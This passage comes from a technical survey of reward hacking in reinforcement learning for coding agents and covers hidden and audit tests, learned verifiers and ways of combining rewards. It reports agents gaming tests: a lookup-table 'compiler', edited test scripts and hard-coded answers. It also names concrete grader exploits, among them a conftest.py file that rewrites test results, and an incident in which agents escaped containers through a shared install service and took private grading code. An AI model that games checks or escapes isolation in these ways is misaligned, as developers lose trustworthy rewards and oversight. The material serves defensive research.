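Many of these exploits require the agent to read the tests or access the program that runs them, so developers can defend against them by hiding some tests and moving the grader out of the agent's reach. Neither defence is permanent. Even a test the agent never sees affects its reward, and training on that reward passes some information about the test to the model.

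### Three sets of tests

Visible tests give the agent feedback while it works, and hidden tests set the reward after it submits. Audit tests run on the same submissions but never affect the reward, so developers can use them to check whether the reward still reflects the quality of the work. Pipelines that mine tasks from pull requests usually use all the tests to compute the reward, so a developer who wants audit tests has to hold some back or write new ones.

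In their study of pytest exploits, Hu and colleagues used a leaky grader to set the reward and a strict grader to score the same submissions without affecting training. The difference between the two pass rates is the share of submissions that earned an undeserved reward.

A separate grader can also reveal reward hacking when the reward doesn't come from tests. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one language model set the reward by checking medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, while a separate reference panel scored the model being trained every 25 steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought training was still going well.

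Audit tests check whether the solutions rewarded on the training tasks were correct, whereas a benchmark of new tasks measures how well the model performs outside those tasks.

### How the reward wears out hidden tests

Suppose a hidden test for the bill-splitting app requires the first person to pay the spare penny, but the issue doesn't specify who should pay it. In a group of eight rollouts, only the patches that charge the first person pass, so the update makes that choice more likely. After a few groups, the model has learned this requirement without reading the test.

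A binary reward answers one yes-or-no question about the tests, so it reveals at most one bit of information. If a share p of the rollouts passes, the average amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when half the rollouts pass, about 0.81 when a quarter pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. Partial credit can reveal more. The fraction passed out of 20 tests has 21 possible values, which is up to 4.4 bits.

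The DeepSWE training run made about 23 rollouts per task, so its rewards could reveal up to 23 bits about each task's tests, enough to distinguish about eight million possibilities. Training is meant to convey much of this information, because learning what a sound test requires means learning to do the task. But where the tests differ from the specification, the model also learns the tests' mistakes.

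A rough calculation shows how much this weakens hidden tests as a measurement. Take a program chosen before anyone runs the tests. The chance that its pass rate on k randomly chosen tests exceeds its true pass rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2kε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. But B bits of reward can steer training towards any of 2ᴮ programs, and one of them may do well on these particular tests by luck. The chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most

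2ᴮ × exp(−2kε²).

To keep this chance below 5% for an error of ten percentage points, a developer needs about 950 tests per task when B is 23, but only about 150 audit tests, for which B is zero. The 950 is a worst case, since training doesn't use the information nearly that efficiently. Still, a given number of audit tests always measures more reliably than the same number of hidden tests that set the reward.

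Audit tests also become less reliable if developers act on the results. Choosing the best of 32 checkpoints by audit score reveals up to five bits of information about the tests, which raises the number of tests needed from 150 to about 320.

### Dividing the tests

Hidden tests should check the same specification as the visible ones without repeating their cases. If the two sets are too similar, a program that hard-codes answers to the visible cases may also pass the hidden ones. Hidden tests that differ too much may require behaviour nobody asked for, and so reject correct patches.

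If the visible test for the bill-splitting app splits £10.00 among three people, hidden tests could split £11.00, which leaves two pennies over, and £9.00, which leaves none. Another could split two pence among three people, so that somebody pays nothing. These tests all follow from the requirement that the app not lose money. A test for refunds would be unfair if the issue doesn't mention them.

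The easiest way to divide an existing suite is to hold back a random sample. This catches hard-coded answers, but it is weak against a program that handles most cases correctly. If a program fails on a share q of the suite's cases, m random tests catch it with a probability of about

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

A program that fails on 5% of cases has a 60% chance of passing ten random tests. Developers can catch more faulty programs by choosing cases where they are more likely to fail, such as combinations of features or unusual sizes. Developers should keep near-identical cases on the same side of the split between visible and hidden tests.

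Audit tests should come from a different author or method than the tests that set the reward, because tests written together tend to have the same gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used 378 short Python problems with about three original tests each, plus roughly a hundred more per problem that another project had generated. The two sets had no test in common on 313 of the problems.

Repository tasks seldom have enough tests to hold some back, and new tests need checking against the reference fix. An audit can also compare a patch's behaviour directly with that of the reference fix. Rajan did this for 873 trajectories from the training data of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch had passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the issue describes.

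### Measuring the gap on large programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses combinations of features to build audit tests for 30 large tasks. In each task, the agent writes a whole program from a specification and some starter code. The reference programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each visible test exercises one feature, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification says that the features must work together, and the reference program passes both suites. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average. The measure is

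gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The experiment used three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. In each run, the agent repeatedly revised its program under one of three search strategies. Nearly every combination finished close to the maximum score on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps, although even the strongest models had some gap.

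The gap was also larger on larger tasks. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, but with a lot of scatter (R² = 0.21). Some of the increase could come from large programs having fewer visible tests per line, rather than from size itself. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, or roughly one per 100 lines of a short reference program and one per 840 lines of a long one.

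The most extreme case was a C compiler written by Codex. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search strategy kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

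More searching did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team found a similar trend when agents optimised 43 small GPU programs. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself, while the private measure was the speed of a full training job that used it. The gap between success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

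Zhao and colleagues also added tests of feature combinations to the visible tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. More visible tests seem to help when the agent can make the features work together but previously had no feedback on whether they did.

### What a failed held-out test means

*SpecBench* calls this difference the "reward hacking gap", but a program can also fail held-out tests because of an honest bug. One agent built a database with separate code for each feature, and the parts couldn't share information about joined tables. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified. Khalifa and colleagues likewise warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough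 to establish hacking.

A 186,000-line compiler that nobody had optimised on *SpecBench* provides a useful check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different suite of more than 900 C programs.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
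| Database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler written under supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The supervised compiler's gap was 14.5 points, larger than the unfinished compiler's, even though it can't have gamed the visible tests, which played no part in its development. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. It was developed against a different suite, which contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against that suite, but it looks more like an ordinary omission that the tests failed to reveal.

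The size of the gap also depends on which tests the developers hold out. Of the 299 held-out compiler tests, 150 came from the suite that the supervised compiler already passed. Without them, the compiler would have passed about 99 of 149 tests, or 66%, and the gap would have been about 31 points. A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so developers should look at the held-out score as well as the gap.

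### Held-out tests compared with a model judge

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that held-out tests did little to improve the detection of cheating. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with most of the test cases and a testing script that the agents could edit. They held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also used a script to detect edits to the test files and had several language models read each final program. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

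Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as one that accepted only one of many valid answers. On the other 145, clear cheating was rare. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three submissions, Codex hard-coded them in one, and Gemini CLI edited the testing script once. Claude Code also submitted 30 "heuristic" programs, which work for some inputs and guess for the rest. One tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones.

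Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic programs passed every test because the contest's own tests covered the difficult inputs poorly. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing results on the two suites could not expose them.

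Edit detection found little of use. In one case Gemini edited a script but its program was correct, and in five others it deleted the test files after its program had passed. GPT-5, used as a judge, was the best of the three methods on the Codex and Claude Code submissions. It raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks on the sound problems, but raised two false alarms and missed two hacks on the nine faulty problems.

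These results probably overstate how well the judge performs. People reviewed the flagged programs but only a sample of the others, so a hack that every method missed would usually have counted as honest. The comparison also rests on only 12 confirmed hacks.

The two studies used different kinds of held-out tests. If the held-out tests are a random sample from one suite, they contain the same kinds of cases as the visible tests, so a heuristic that works on the visible tests often works on the held-out ones. *SpecBench* instead holds out tests of combinations that the visible tests never exercise. Its programs are also much longer. A judge can read a whole contest program, but it would struggle to notice that two parts of a database handle column names differently. Gabor and colleagues therefore expect judges to do worse on large codebases, and *ImpossibleBench* had already found that judges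 were less accurate on repository tasks than on short problems.

The studies also measured different things. *EVILGENIE* examined which agents had cheated, and for that purpose, failing a program because of an unintentional bug is a false alarm, but a test used for reward should fail that program. On the 145 sound problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test, and none of them deserved full reward. Held-out tests can therefore improve the reward even if they detect cheating poorly.

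### Keeping the grader out of reach

Hidden tests protect the reward only if the agent can't read them or change the result. To prevent both, the training system can take three steps after each rollout:

1. Extract the agent's changes as a patch and discard its container, along with any altered tools or background programs.
2. Apply the patch in a fresh container and restore the test files from a protected copy.
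3. Run the hidden tests there and record the verdict somewhere the submitted code can't write to.

Many benchmarks don't protect their tests and graders from the agent. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) reports that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software tasks, stored its test files so insecurely that an agent could overwrite them and pass every test. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an agent that attacked the graders of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

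*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger Berkeley study, followed in May. It introduced BenchJack, a tool in which a coding agent looks for places where the grader relies on something the tested agent can control, then writes a working exploit using only information and actions available in an official run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them. Most flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. Failures to separate the agent from the grader were less common than some other flaws, but they tended to make every task in a benchmark exploitable.

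SWE-bench was vulnerable even though its grader accepts only a patch and restores the listed test files. A patch can include a `conftest.py` file, which the grader leaves in place because it isn't on the list, and that file can change every test result. Developers can prevent this by restoring or removing every file that affects how the tests run, or by accepting changes only to source files. But some correct fixes need to change a configuration file, and a strict filter would reject them.

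A fresh container also doesn't help if pytest and the submitted code share a process. A safer grader runs the submitted code in a separate process, sends it inputs, and accepts only text or numbers in return. Unlike custom objects, these can't change how the grader tests equality. If the code exits before returning a result, the grader counts a failure. This works well for command-line programs and web servers, but many repository tests call internal functions directly and would need rewriting.

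Terminal tasks are harder to protect because the result may be a running server or a repaired database, which a patch can't capture. The grader then has to inspect a machine that the agent has controlled.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether developers can fix an insecure grader afterwards. They had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but they reduced the share of tasks open to a new attack by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The four benchmarks that improved most already had features such as strong isolation and structured test output. After up to three more rounds of attack and repair, less than 10% of tasks on each of these four were still open to attack, and none were on WebArena and OSWorld. Claude Code was both attacker and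 defender, so a different attacker might still find new exploits.

These audits show what an agent could do, but they don't measure how often agents do it. Exploits dropped sharply in Thaman's hardened environments, though, which suggests that closing such routes matters in practice.

### Attacks through the surrounding systems

Hidden tests can also leak through the agent's scaffold. *CoHARL* (2026) describes a training method that improves the agent and its scaffold together. An automated proposer edits the scaffold's code and could insert the hidden tests into the agent's instructions. The developers disabled access to the tests and added a check on every proposed edit. In one six-round search, the check rejected all six proposals because they tried to restore access. The developers found no such access in the code of the five scaffolds accepted in their main run, but they note that reading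 the code doesn't rule out other ways for the tests to leak.

Running the grader on a separate machine protects it only if the agent cannot break into that machine. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated containers and attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), agents retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's research computers on July 19.

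OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of this behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the incident, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced the searches. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied it and received a high reward.

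The containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for installing software that did have internet access. Agents used this service to exchange messages and to get online. Isolating a grader therefore also requires checking every service and password that its machines share with the agent's machines.

Keeping the real grader secret did not stop the attacks either. Some agents had read the evaluation's public code and concluded that the grader would check how they had found each answer. Agents that already had the right answer therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not affect their scores because OpenAI's internal version had no such check.

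## Combining tests with learned verifiers

Even a secure grader gives every passing patch the same reward, no matter how weak the tests are. Developers have tried to get more information from each attempt by adding an execution-free verifier, a model that scores a patch or trajectory by reading it instead of running the code. A hybrid verifier combines this score with test results.

The usual execution-free verifier is a language model fine-tuned on past attempts, each labelled correct or incorrect. It reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, then predicts the word YES or NO. Its score is

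s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Since the score can take any value from 0 to 1, ties are rare. However, the labels usually come from running tests, so the verifier can learn the tests' mistakes. It also reads the agent's description of its own work, which may be wrong.

### Choosing among finished patches

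In April 2025, Jain and colleagues used a hybrid verifier to choose which of an agent's attempts to submit. The agent made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The verifier could not use the benchmark's hidden tests, so a second agent wrote new ones. The rule for choosing a patch has three steps:

1. Keep the n patches with the highest learned scores.
2. Among these, favour the patches that pass the most of the project's existing tests.
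3. Add each remaining patch's learned score to the number of new tests it passes, and submit the patch with the highest total.

Suppose there are four patches and n is 3.

| Patch | Learned score | New tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 7 | 7.92 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9 | 9.88 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 9 | 9.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 10 | removed |

If the first three patches do equally well on the existing tests, the rule submits patch 2. Using only the new tests would select patch 4, and using only the learned score would select patch 1. In the last step, the learned score can only break ties, because it is at most 1 and each test counts for one point. It has a much larger effect on the result in the first step, where it can exclude a patch that passes every test.

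The agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt. Choosing among 26 attempts raised this to 43.7% with tests alone, 42.8% with the learned score alone, and 51.0% with both. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 64.4%. Agents now score far higher on this benchmark, but the experiment shows why tests and a learned score work well together.

The tests produced many ties. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many of the others passed on the unrepaired code or failed on the gold patch. Tests that accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on some tasks. Removing patches with low learned scores limits the harm, because a toxic test can then favour only a patch with a high learned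 score. Without that step, the hybrid solved 49.8% of tasks.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the learned verifier had a different weakness, relying on the agent's claims of success instead of judging the code. When they trained it on the patch alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. When it predicted YES for a wrong SymPy patch, it gave the most attention to passages in which the agent claimed to have fixed the bug and handled the edge cases.

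This probably explains only part of the drop. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its commands and their output lowered the result only to 41.4%. Most of the drop therefore came from removing the commands and output, which are legitimate evidence. Attention is also a weak guide to what causes a prediction. Still, a verifier that gives any weight to claims of success has a flaw that training could exploit.

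### Why a good selector can be a poor reward

Using a verifier as a training reward changes the model that writes later patches, while using it to choose among finished patches only affects which one is picked. If a verifier overrates long explanations, selecting with it will sometimes pick a wrong patch that has one. Training with it will make the model write more long explanations.

Even choosing among many candidates can expose a verifier's errors. If it badly overrates 1% of wrong attempts, the chance of at least one such attempt among 32 wrong ones is more than a quarter. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025; later presented at ICLR 2026) saw this problem in some verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, which made worse choices as the number of candidates grew.

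They then compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at choosing among an agent's attempts. Verifier A raised the agent's score by 4.7 percentage points and verifier B by 4.5. When each verifier supplied the reward for training, the agent improved steadily with A, but the run with B became unstable and collapsed.

To select a correct attempt, a verifier only needs to score one above all the others. In training, the scores of the other attempts matter too, so Shum and colleagues also measured AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and verifier A's was 0.095 higher than B's. A verifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the attempts it scores near 0.7 are correct. Verifier A's average calibration error was about a third of B's.

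A perfectly calibrated verifier can still be useless for training. If 40% of attempts are correct, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but the model can't learn anything from its scores. Shum and colleagues' argument that a perfectly calibrated score introduces no systematic bias into training is therefore too strong. Some calibration errors are also harmless. A verifier that gives correct attempts 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4 produces the same GRPO advantages as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, because normalisation removes the difference in scale. The damaging errors are uneven ones, such as overconfidence about a particular kind of wrong patch.

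Their AUC also pools attempts from different tasks. A verifier could raise its pooled AUC by scoring attempts at easy tasks higher, but this wouldn't help in training because GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. Verifiers A and B were also trained on different mixtures of data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of AUC and calibration. It does show that a verifier that is good at choosing between attempts doesn't necessarily make a good reward.

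Shum and colleagues trained their final verifier, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 trajectories, with two successful attempts for every failed one. A verifier trained on only 500 examples had seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. SWE-RM can read 256,000 tokens at once, whereas a verifier limited to 32,000 could score only 12.5% of the test trajectories. Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

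The SWE-RM paper then compares three rewards for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model: tests alone, SWE-RM alone, and both. In the combined reward, where s is SWE-RM's score, an attempt that passes the tests gets 1 + s, one that fails gets s, and one that the agent never finishes gets s − 0.5. The model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 51.8% with tests alone. SWE-RM alone produced faster gains at first but weaker final results. A fourth run used a poorly calibrated verifier trained on only 5,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on other benchmarks.

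| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The gains from combining are modest. Each result on SWE-bench Verified comes from one attempt per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of one agent could differ by three points or more. But the combined reward gave the best results on all five benchmarks, so luck alone is a less likely explanation. The poor verifier hurt results much more than the good one helped.

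The combined reward could help in the example of eight rollouts from the discussion of reward errors, where rollout 2 was correct but failed the tests and rollout 3 was wrong but passed. Suppose a good verifier gives every correct patch 0.9 and every wrong one 0.2.

| Rollout | Patch | Tests | Combined reward | Advantage, tests alone | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | pass | 1.9 | +1.73 | +2.11 |
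| 2 | correct | fail | 0.9 | −0.58 | +0.45 |
| 3 | wrong | pass | 1.2 | +1.73 | +0.95 |
| 4 to 8 | wrong | fail | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.70 |

Training now reinforces the correct patch that failed the tests. It also reinforces the wrong patch that passed, but about half as strongly as before. The wrong patch still gets a higher reward than rollout 2 because the test result outweighs the difference in learned scores. If the agent could get the verifier to score the wrong patch 0.95, that patch would also get a higher reward than rollout 1.

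### Checklists for each task

A single score gives developers little to check when they suspect a mistake. A verifier can instead explain its verdict. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu (2026) trained 30-billion-parameter models to do this for coding trajectories, raising their accuracy from 57% to 78%.

Another approach is to break the judgment into a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a repository before the fix and write a rubric for the task. The criteria covered the location and size of the change, the issue's requirements, side effects such as weakened tests, and the likely behaviour of the code. GPT-5 then read each patch and marked every criterion as met or unmet. The score is

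S = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

GPT-5 saw only the issue, the rubric and the patch, so the agent's claims could not influence it. When Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts per task, choosing among them by rubric solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.6% using tests written by the same Claude model and 37.1% using a model that judged each patch without a rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining generated tests with rubrics could work better than either alone.

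Exploring the repository makes the rubric's criteria more specific, but sometimes too specific. For one SymPy task, a rubric written without access to the code required a change to the right part of the parser, while one written with access specified the class and method to add. The second rubric is easier to check, but like a narrow test, it could reject a correct fix made elsewhere. Among patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric-based objections as useful, often because the patch missed an edge case or the root cause. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken.

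In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) told their rubric writer to include only criteria that any correct solution could meet. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems. Within a task, a passing patch outscored a failing one 82.6% of the time on average. This measure suits GRPO better than a pooled AUC because, like GRPO, it compares attempts at the same task. But on 9% of the tasks with both passes and failures, the rubric did no better than chance, and 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

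The rubrics also became less useful for stronger systems. On average, the weakest system's passing patches scored 0.480 higher than its failing ones, while the strongest system's scored only 0.062 higher. Better agents may make mistakes that are harder to see. Their failing patches may also be nearly correct, or correct but wrongly rejected by the tests. Aggarwal and Hu found overly strict tests in most of the tasks that no leading system solved, so the test labels are least reliable where the strongest systems fail. The rubrics may therefore lose less accuracy on stronger systems than these scores suggest.

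Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, much more than regrading with the same rubric did. If training uses one rubric for each task, a missing criterion will affect every attempt, and the model can learn to exploit it. Developers could try writing a new rubric each time a task comes up, at a median cost of about 25 cents per rubric. Mistakes that differ between rubrics would then act more like random noise, but any mistake shared by all the rubrics would remain.

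Rubrics can also score an agent's steps before it finishes a task. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to give an agent feedback on intermediate steps during reinforcement learning, then uses the same scoring model to discard unpromising actions during later tasks. This feedback gives the agent more information about where it went wrong than a single result at the end, but the agent can also earn reward for steps that only look like progress.

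### A new target for gaming

The main objection to a learned verifier is that the agent can learn to score well without writing correct code. A persuasive explanation or a more elaborate-looking solution may be enough to raise its score.

*The Verification Horizon* provides evidence from frontend tasks, in which an agent builds web pages. Tests alone can't establish whether a page looks good, so the Qwen Team used language models as judges. One judge used a rubric to assess the source code and screenshots. In an evaluation of eight models on 671 tasks, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.905 with the human ranking. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Ties may explain part of the low agreement, but it is still a concern for training, which depends on comparisons between individual attempts. Errors that cancel out in a model's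 average score can remain within a group of rollouts.

The team then compared three judges as training rewards. Two were static, meaning they did not operate the page. Models trained with these two learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. This raised the judges' scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

The third judge was interactive. A model planned actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. A program carried them out in a real browser and recorded the results, and a judge model scored the recording against the rubric. With this reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher than with either static judge.

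The Qwen Team attributes the difference to grading what the page does instead of its source code. This is reasonable, but the interactive judge also received the source code, so the design does not completely rule out the same exploit. An agent might also learn which actions the planner usually tries and make only those work. The experiment covers one kind of task, and three training runs can't show how long the advantage would last.

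Still, the interactive judge had better evidence, because it could see a button fail even if the code behind it looked impressive. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) similarly recommends that the verifier for rubric-graded tasks be an agent working in the same environment as the agent it grades. It should have access to the final files and the same tools, and decide for itself what to inspect, but its access should be limited so that it can't change the work it is grading.

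The objection is weaker when developers use a learned judge only to repair or filter tasks, because the agent is not rewarded for satisfying the judge. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a pipeline that reviews solutions to check test verdicts while building its training set. During training, the reward comes from tests alone. Developers can also use models to monitor how an agent reached its solution, but penalizing the agent based on the monitor's verdict gives it an incentive to evade the monitor.

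### Four ways to combine the scores

Let t be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and let s be the learned score. Four simple rules are:

- Use the tests as a gate, with reward t × s. A failing patch gets nothing, and the learned score grades the patches that pass.
- Take a weighted sum, with reward (1 − w)t + ws, where w is the weight of the learned score.
- Break ties by adding a small multiple of s to t, so that the learned score affects only the order of patches with the same test verdict.
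- Give the learned verifier a veto. A patch earns 1 if it passes the tests and its learned score is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies these rules to four patches, with a weight of 0.7 in the sum, a tie-breaking bonus of 0.1s, and a veto threshold of 0.5. The last patch is wrong and fails the tests, but the agent that wrote it has learned to fool the verifier.

| Patch | t | s | Gate | Weighted sum | Tie-breaking | Veto |
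|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Correct, fails | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Wrong, passes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Wrong, fails, fools the verifier | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

Only the weighted sum ranks the correct patch that failed above the wrong patch that passed, but it also ranks the patch that fools the verifier above both. This happens because a verifier weight w large enough to override incorrect test results can also override correct ones. If w is below 0.5, every passing patch outranks every failing one, and the verifier only affects the ranking among patches with the same test result. Shum and colleagues use a reward equivalent to w = 0.5, so a failing patch can at best tie with a passing one.

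The strongest evidence against simply adding the scores comes from maths. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared answer checkers on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to verify automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A learned reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Mixing the two kinds of reward without restrictions made training less stable.

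They therefore rescaled the learned scores separately for answers that the rule-based checker accepted and rejected. Rejected answers receive rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β, so the ranges can't overlap if α + β is less than 1. They also gave more weight to problems on which the learned scores varied widely. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 66.3 on hard-to-verify problems, compared with 57.1 for the rule-based reward alone and 54.6 for the learned reward alone.

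Wu and colleagues applied a tie-breaking rule to coding agents, in which the model being trained judges pairs of its own attempts that have the same test verdict. The judge sees the gold patch, which is hidden from the agent. It reads a summary that keeps the agent's commands and shortened outputs but omits its thinking, so the agent has less opportunity to persuade the judge. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a ranking, and the ranking into a bonus or penalty. In the main experiments, only failed attempts received a bonus or penalty, and it was at most 0.15, so no failed attempt could score higher than a pass.

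After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified with this method and 32.1% with tests alone. Qwen3-32B gained 1.1 points after 270 steps. A control run with random bonuses of the same size brought no gain, so the judge's preferences probably caused the improvement. Ranking successful attempts as well did not improve the results. The error estimates cover repeated evaluations of the finished models, not repeated training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

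Tie-breaking can be risky even when the bonus is small. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, seven with a reward of 0.20 and one with 0.25. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the slightly better failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only success in a group of eight would get. The judge's scores then completely determine what the model learns from that group. Leaving out the division, as the DeepSWE developers did, reduces the advantage to about 0.04.

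A veto or a gate avoids this risk, because a patch that fails the tests can't earn any reward from a high verifier score. Neither can accept a correct patch that the tests reject, and both may reject other correct patches. Suppose the tests accept 20% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones, and a veto then rejects 70% of the wrong patches that passed and 15% of the correct ones. The false-positive rate falls from 20% to 6%, but the false-negative rate rises from 10% to 23.5%. Youden's index barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.705. If the tests had accepted only 5% of wrong patches, the same veto would lower the index from 0.85 to 0.75.

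A veto therefore makes the most sense when the tests accept many wrong patches. If the tests mainly reject correct patches, only a learned score with substantial weight can help, and the verifier must be hard to exploit. If the main problem is that every attempt fails, a bounded tie-breaker makes more sense. None of these studies compared all four rules on the same coding tasks, so the choice depends mostly on which errors a developer expects. The rule by Jain and colleagues combines a veto with a tie-breaker, but they tested it only for choosing among finished patches.

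## Logging failures and monitoring trajectories

No matter how developers combine tests with a learned score, the reward is a single number that doesn't show how the agent earned it. An agent can get a reward of 0 because it wrote a wrong patch, because the container crashed, or because the tests reject correct patches. It can get a reward of 1 by fixing the bug or by downloading the fix. Developers need a record of each rollout to tell these cases apart, and a rule for how each case affects the reward.

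### What to record

| Record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Every token, marked as written by the model or returned by a tool | Updates applied to the wrong text |
| Commands, with their output and exit codes | Searches for the fix, and commands that failed through no fault of the agent |
| Files opened and edited | Changes to tests or settings, and leftover copies of the solution |
| Network requests and Git operations | Retrieval of the fix |
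| The final patch | Hard-coded answers, and flaky verdicts when developers rerun the tests |
| The result of every required test | Faulty tests and crashed test runs |
| Versions of the container image and the test list | Verdicts that changed after an update |
| Memory and time used, and why each process ended | Crashes and timeouts |

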